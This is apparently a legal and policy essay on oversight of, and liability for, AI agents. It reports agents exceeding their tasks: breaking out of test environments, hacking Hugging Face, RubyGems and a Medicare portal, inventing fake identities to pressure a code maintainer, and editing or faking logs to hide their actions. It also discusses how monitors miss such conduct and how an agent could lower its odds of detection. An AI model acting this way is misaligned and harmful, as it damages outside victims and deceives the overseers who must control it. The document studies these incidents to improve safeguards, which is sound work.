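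The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project, led by Eleni Nerantzi, takes a related approach, placing AI agents between persons and things. On this view, an agent may break the law intentionally but, like a child, can't be blamed or punished for it. Unlike a child, it has designers who can intervene in its decisions in advance. They could build in a compliance mechanism, such as a "deterrence formula" that draws on the economics of crime. Only people who leave the mechanism out or delegate carelessly would be punished.

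In the economics of crime, an offender compares what he would gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a theft brings in $200,000 and one thief in ten gets caught, a fine has to exceed $2 million to deter it. An AI agent designed to make the same calculation could improve its result by lowering the chance of detection. It would be safer to penalise the agent for the theft itself, whether or not anyone would find out. But training can penalise only the thefts that the training process recognises, so detection remains a problem during training.

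The project's proposal about punishment may be the more useful half. If a company had a legal duty to install such a mechanism, a prosecutor could charge it with failing to do so, without having to find anyone who wanted the theft. A court would still have to decide how good the mechanism had to be, as it does with a firm's anti-bribery procedures.

### Monitoring single actions and whole runs

Many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, because every step can look acceptable while the series leads to a result nobody would approve. In the original payroll theft, only a monitor that assessed the steps together would detect that a firm's wages were being sent to an account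 in a false name.

OpenAI came to this view after it gave some staff access to a model built for very long tasks. Earlier models had stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI withdrew access and built a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops. It also found that its models became worse at retaining their instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them.

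OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. These results are limited evidence because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around these same failures. The severity ratings also look too lenient. One missed command would have shut down every program the agent could stop on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out.

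Checks on single actions are still worth having because they can stop an action before it takes effect. For example, if a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, Anthropic's new monitor for its own tests blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor of whole runs needs several steps before it can recognise a pattern, and by then some of those steps have taken effect.

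Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents it had discovered. A new monitor caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The hacking filters on one of Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three main incidents, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Written reasoning has become a less reliable signal, and monitors that depended on it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic ran these tests with hindsight, so the monitors may do worse on an incident nobody has seen before.

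A monitor that has stopped working is hard to tell from one with nothing to report, since neither raises an alarm. An operator can test its monitor by mixing staged incidents in with real runs and counting how many it detects. Without this test, the operator may learn of a failure only from a victim, or not at all. The results would also be much better evidence of care than a statement that the operator had a monitor.

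Which runs are monitored also matters. OpenAI says that before August it focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor all the training and other runs in which its models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. A claimant could use that figure as the burden of the precaution in Hand's formula for negligence.

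### Who may halt a run

OpenAI's monitor for long runs can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. This works for mistakes that would hurt the user, such as deleting his files. It would not stop a user who intends the harm, such as the man at lunch, who would resume the theft. If the likely victim is somebody else, the operator should decide whether to resume.

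OpenAI leaves it to its staff to decide whether to pause its own training and tests. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the staff on call had let the test continue.

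An hour can still be too long. In the Hugging Face breach, a server returned internal files at 04:38 on 11 July, and credentials for the company's main systems were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. A pause an hour after the files were returned, at 05:38, would have been too late to keep those credentials secret, but it would have come more than ten hours before an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server.

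People may also dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use too long. A written rule like OpenAI's makes such a mistake easier to prove. The company has good evidence of care if its staff followed the rule, but a claimant can hold the company to that rule if they ignored it. A jury is likely to take a breach of an internal rule seriously, though the breach doesn't prove negligence.

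### Pausing training, and the case for starting again

A developer can also stop work on a model before anyone gives it a task, as OpenAI did for different purposes in the summer of 2026. Right after the Hugging Face breach, as a containment measure, it stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let each kind of work restart once it judged that work safe. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

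At that date OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, more because of doubts about the model than about the environment. OpenAI was first training and testing on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and collect more evidence that the model would do as its developers intended.

Anthropic paused its external hacking tests and some of its riskier training in the same period. It had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. During that freeze, it found faults in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's public models did. If this holds outside simulations, fixing the training tasks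 may prevent some break-ins that monitoring would otherwise have to catch.

The value of a pause depends on the conditions that must be met before work resumes. A two-week pause might end before the repairs are finished, and it has no effect on models already in use or on other developers. In a later policy statement, OpenAI describes something closer to a condition. Its Astra model had to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before more staff could use it. The company also promises to slow or stop work on any system it can't adequately safeguard.

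*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case for a training run would make the condition for starting it explicit. The developer would first have to argue that the run was safe enough, and support each part of the argument with evidence. For example, it might claim that the model can't reach the internet and attach that morning's test, or claim that staff would stop a breakout within an hour and attach the results of a drill.

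This might have prevented Anthropic's incidents if the reviewer had insisted on a test of the connection, which would have exposed the mistake, instead of accepting an assurance from Irregular that would have repeated it. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a similar weakness. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. They had missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

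In court, a good safety case would help show that the developer had considered the danger and taken reasonable steps against it. But it would also show which dangers the developer knew about and accepted, so the company's lawyers may prefer a vague safety case. To encourage candor, a regulator could require developers to list the remaining risks, so that omitting a risk would leave a company worse off than disclosing it.

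## Using outside checks and reporting what happened

Even an agent that gets past all of its operator's limits usually needs something that an outsider can refuse to provide, such as a bank account, a place to publish code or a login to somebody else's system. Outsiders also see things that never appear in the operator's log, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the operator's monitors.

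### What outsiders can see and refuse

| Outsider | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software registry | How fast accounts and packages appear, and what the packages contain | New accounts and packages | Who runs the accounts |
| Maintainer of a software project | A proposed change and the account behind it | The change | Whether its supporters are different people |
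| Hiring platform | Every errand one account posts | A listing or a payment | Errands posted on other sites |
| Bank | Who opened an account and what arrives in it | The account, or the release of money | Why the payer changed the account number |
| Cloud host | Which customer rents a computer, and how much traffic it sends | Further service | What the customer wants the computer for |
| The target | Logins and commands on its own systems | Access | What the agent did before it arrived |

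The bank has two good chances to stop the payroll theft. At 12:06 it can ask for proof of identity before it opens the account, which would end the theft before anyone lies to the clerk. At 17:00 it can hold a payment that sends a whole firm's wages to an account five hours old. The payroll company knows that the payee has changed, but only the bank knows how new the account is.

An outsider also needs a reason to look. Since October 2024, Britain has given banks one by generally making the bank that receives a transfer pay half of the refund when a fraudster tricked a consumer or very small business into sending it. A hiring platform has less reason to look, because it earns a fee on each listing and loses little if five harmless errands turn out to be parts of one harmful plan.

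### The maintainer who refused the code

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had proposed adding malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

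AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

I would not use these rates to predict what either model does elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately left the internet open. A faulty prompt also led agents in some runs to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its rules, though agents in other runs misbehaved with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

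The maintainer was a good check partly because they didn't know the agent's task was hacking. Anyone reading the agent's log would have expected to find hacking in it, but the maintainer saw only a stranger offering suspicious code. However, the agent tried to influence the maintainer by inventing people to support the change. Requiring two approvals doesn't help if one agent runs both accounts, so at least one approval should come from somebody the maintainers already know.

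AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment, but a less careful person might have run it on an ordinary laptop.

### The flood at RubyGems

In May, new accounts published hundreds of malicious packages within a couple of days on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reports that the registry stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May and planned to limit how quickly anyone could create them. It removed more than 500 packages and reopened registration on 16 May, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*. RubyGems took these steps without knowing who was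 behind the accounts. Existing users could still upload and download packages throughout.

Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in the name or author field, which is weak evidence because anyone could have put it there. The packages also fetched the same kinds of documents, by the same methods, as agents that had taken over a little-used German wiki. OpenAI had admitted that those agents were its own. Willison (2026), commenting in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this resemblance the most convincing part of the case.

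OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the registry. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* quotes its statement that the agents "used the RubyGems platform to access the internet to carry out benign tasks". The statement does not settle whether they published every package, or whether they tried to steal users' API keys, which are passwords for programs. Kitts and colleagues infer the attempted theft from code in the packages, without access to the agents' reasoning or the rest of their activity. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts succeeded, and says its data cannot prove that AI agents made the packages. OpenAI's agents very probably caused the flood, but a court would want to see OpenAI's logs before deciding what the agents had tried to do.

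Kitts and colleagues say that, as far as people in the RubyGems community knew, OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison offers two possible explanations, that OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs or that it found the attack and kept quiet. The word "benign" suggests a third, that staff may have seen the traffic and classed it as successful research because the agents were mostly collecting public documents from British local councils. A review that searches only for stolen secrets could miss damage to a service the agents used along the way.

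### Tying an agent to its operator

RubyGems could close registration, but it had nobody to contact. Several proposals would give each agent an identity that can be traced to a responsible company, much as a number plate can be traced to a car's owner.

The most developed American version is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. It covers agents that manage a consumer's shopping, bookings or accounts on large online platforms. Under the earlier discussion draft, as described in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, platforms would have to provide special interfaces that only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission could use. A user could withdraw an agent's authority and have the platform notified. A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered or had repeatedly engaged in fraud. The agent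 would also have to record its actions in real time.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, would find or write protocols for verifying an agent's identity and actions. The firm also notes that the bill does not cover an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. This kind of agent is the hardest to identify, and a thief would prefer it.

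The draft also requires the agent to give its records to the user unless the user has told it to delete them. This exception protects the privacy of someone buying medicine, but it would let the man who ordered the payroll theft erase the best evidence against him. The bill could instead let users hide their records from the provider's staff but require a sealed copy that only a court could open.

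The bill also does not settle who pays when a properly identified agent does something that nobody authorised. It is still in committee, and it would have done little about the RubyGems or Hugging Face incidents, because OpenAI's agents were not shopping on anyone's behalf in either case.

Identification can also point to the wrong person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face logged in with other people's credentials, so investigators relying on the login record would have identified an innocent user. An operator can reduce this problem by adding the identifying mark where traffic leaves its network, beyond the agent's control. If an agent found another way out, as AISI's did with Tor, its traffic would lack the mark and stand out to the operator.

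### What to do after stopping a run

The operator first has to contain the incident. AISI staff ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. Containment has to include credentials the agent found, accounts it opened and messages it left for other agents, since a later run may use them.

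The next step is to preserve evidence, which can conflict with cleaning up. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. Anyone doing this should first copy the material, with its dates and account names, and keep the logs, the prompt, the exact model version and a record of which safeguards were on. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records. If it deletes them to keep the other side from using them, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

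The operator should then tell the victims, even before it fully understands what happened. A useful first message lists the system, the times, the addresses the agent used, any credentials the agent may have seen, and the name of someone who will answer the phone. Victims can use this to search their own records and fix the vulnerability. A public announcement can wait until they have had a chance to do so.

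The operator then reports to regulators or the police within any deadlines that apply. Only after that should anyone decide whether to resume, and the decision should not be left to the person whose project is late. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, tighter network controls, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an independent review by METR. A reasonable condition for restarting is that the operator can explain how the agent got out and has shown in a supervised run that the same route no longer works.

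### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's handling of a break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, shows what happens when the message to the victim comes late. OpenAI had given an experimental model, without the usual safeguards, a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament:

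- 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia): After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, having found it in a review of past runs that followed the Hugging Face breach.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public.
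- 11 September: Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms that the portal has a security hole.
- 19 September: By about this date, nine days after the email, the news has reached the Prime Minister's office.

OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed, and the agent never set out to harm anybody. But for at least 29 days OpenAI knew of a security hole in a government server that the server's owner did not know about, and any criminal who found it in that time could have used it. The warning then sat in Services Australia's inbox for another day and a half, a delay that a telephone call would also have avoided.

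Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This instinct is common and understandable, since a false alarm wastes the victim's time and a wrong detail is embarrassing. But the email was still inaccurate after the wait. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), says the model did retrieve credentials. A security team that trusted the email might have left those passwords unchanged. An early warning to assume that the model had taken credentials would have been less precise but more useful.

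Kwon apologised, as OpenAI had already done in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, even with partial information. In one sign of improvement, Kwon says in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that real-time alarms had already let the company warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours.

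Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The target is often the last outside check, but here it did not detect the breach. Some of the agents' other victims may also have failed to notice. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was still searching about 50 petabytes of old data, at a cost of over $500,000 a day.

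### What the reporting laws require

Kwon described OpenAI's notices as voluntary. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which OpenAI says it would welcome. California, New York and the European Union already have laws that make AI developers report incidents, though New York's takes effect only in January.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
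| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Main rules on high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 or later |

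The deadlines matter less than what counts as an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model and the other by loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

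The Medicare breach fits none of these, so OpenAI could have kept silent without violating SB 53. The Hugging Face breach is less clear-cut, because some agents faked entries in their logs. OpenAI could answer that the agents meant to fool an automated scorer and that the risk was far from catastrophic. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm, for example to health, property or critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU Act comes closer to requiring a report, since developers who sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

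All these reports go to a public authority rather than to the victim, so a developer could meet every deadline without telling the owner of the broken server. A reporting duty also needs a duty to monitor, because where the reporting period runs from discovery, as in California, it never begins for a developer that doesn't read its logs. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare breach and four more to report it, and a 72-hour rule would have shortened only the second delay.

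The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers operators of important services such as energy and hospitals, deals better with Kwon's worry about incomplete facts. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month after that, so operators can report quickly and fill in the details later. An AI law could copy these stages and require the first warning to go to the victim as well.

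### Ordering a developer to shut a model down

Incident reports are of limited use unless the authority receiving them can act. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down, suspend or slow an AI model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, planned for introduction on 23 July. It would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

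Possible triggers for an order include at least ten deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, a model that conceals its abilities or evades a shutdown order, and loss of control. An order issued after the deaths or the damage can only limit further harm. The other triggers could occur early enough to prevent harm, but the government cannot observe them directly and depends on the developer to notice and report them.

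The government should also need stronger evidence than an operator does, because its order would interrupt far more people. Suppose shutting down a popular model costs its users $50 million a day, and a one-day shutdown would prevent a $1 billion disaster if one were coming. The stopping rule gives a threshold of 50 / (50 + 1,000), or nearly 5%, about 19 times the threshold for pausing the payroll agent. Switching off only the model's ability to run code would cost less, so the government could order it on weaker evidence. No order would affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

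### When to tell the police about a user

Most incidents so far involve agents that exceeded a lawful task. A developer faces a different decision when the danger seems to come from the user. On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an education assistant at a school, and then herself.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI had detected her account and passed it to human reviewers, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president. The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it to the police, because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning". The company confirmed that staff had considered a referral (CP24,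 2026). OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

Lawsuits filed in September allege that a safety team at OpenAI recommended telling the police and that leaders overruled it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The suits say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, made the decision, which Kwon calls "absolutely false". No court has ruled on this. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that British Columbia's own suit claims one call to the police could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but it depends on what officers would have found and been able to do eight months before the attack, and the conversations are still not public.

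The imminence requirement was probably the weak part of the old policy. People planning violence may not tell a chatbot the date, and a reviewer who sees a plan in June cannot know that the attack will come in February. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing. O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today.

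A looser rule will send the police to more innocent people. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are preparing an attack. If reviewers flag 40 of those 50 and one in 100,000 of the other users, they will send the police about 5,040 names, more than 99% of them belonging to innocent people. Some of these people will be novelists, and some will be describing violence they fear from somebody else. A wrong report can bring armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis. Those who most need to talk may also stop talking if they learn that the chatbot's owner may call the police.

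The surveillance affects everyone else too, since a company must scan the conversations of 500 million users to find 50. American law on child abuse images offers a compromise. Online services must report such material when they find it, but they do not have to search for it. A similar rule for threats of violence would intrude less than compulsory scanning, though it would also give companies a reason not to look.

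Waiting until conduct legally counts as an attempt would usually be too late for a police referral, as it is for pausing an agent. But a police visit does more harm than a paused run, so a referral needs much better evidence than a pause. The reviewer should look for signs that the user intends to cause the harm, such as access to a weapon, a named person or place, or a return to the same plan over several weeks. Someone trained in assessing threats should decide whether to refer and write down the reasons.

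Closing an account is a poor substitute for deciding whether to refer the user. It takes away the chatbot's help, but the company can no longer see what the user does next, and she can open another account, as this user did. If staff think a user is dangerous enough to ban for planning violence, they should decide whether to refer her at the same time.

In 1969 a student in Berkeley, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her despite the report to the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. The lawyers suing OpenAI in California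 may want a court to extend this duty to the company. OpenAI can reply that it is not a therapist, that it has hundreds of millions of users, and that the duty usually concerns an identifiable victim.

Permission to report does not by itself create a duty to report. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy in June 2025 allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but left the choice to the company. The policy weakens the argument that privacy prevented a referral, but it does not show that the law required one.

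### How reporting affects later liability

When a company discovers that its agent has broken into a system, saying little is often a mistake, because silence can become a second failure that is easier to prove than the first. Lawyers tend to advise it anyway because a company's own statements are usually admissible against it, so a prompt report may help the victim sue.

Suppose a criminal had used the hole in the Medicare portal on 1 September. Services Australia might struggle to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the agent's behaviour in June. Its case about August would be much easier to make, because OpenAI then knew which server had the hole and who owned it, and could have warned the owner with one email. Under Hand's formula, one email is about as small a burden as a precaution can impose. OpenAI could still argue that it had no duty to warn a stranger, but that argument is weak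 because its own agent had found and used the hole.

The Tumbler Ridge case is harder for the victims' lawyers, because OpenAI did not create the danger in the same way and its staff had assessed it. Either side can use the record of that assessment, which shows both that the company took the account seriously and what it knew. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account looks damaging, but the federal rule against using later improvements to prove negligence may keep it from a jury.

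Hiding an incident can also be a crime. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the FTC was investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means actively concealing someone else's felony.

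The misprision charge would probably fail if the intruder were an AI agent that nobody had told to break in, because there would be no felony to conceal. Obstruction does not depend on whether the break-in was a crime, so an employee who deleted the agent's logs to mislead a federal investigation could still go to prison.
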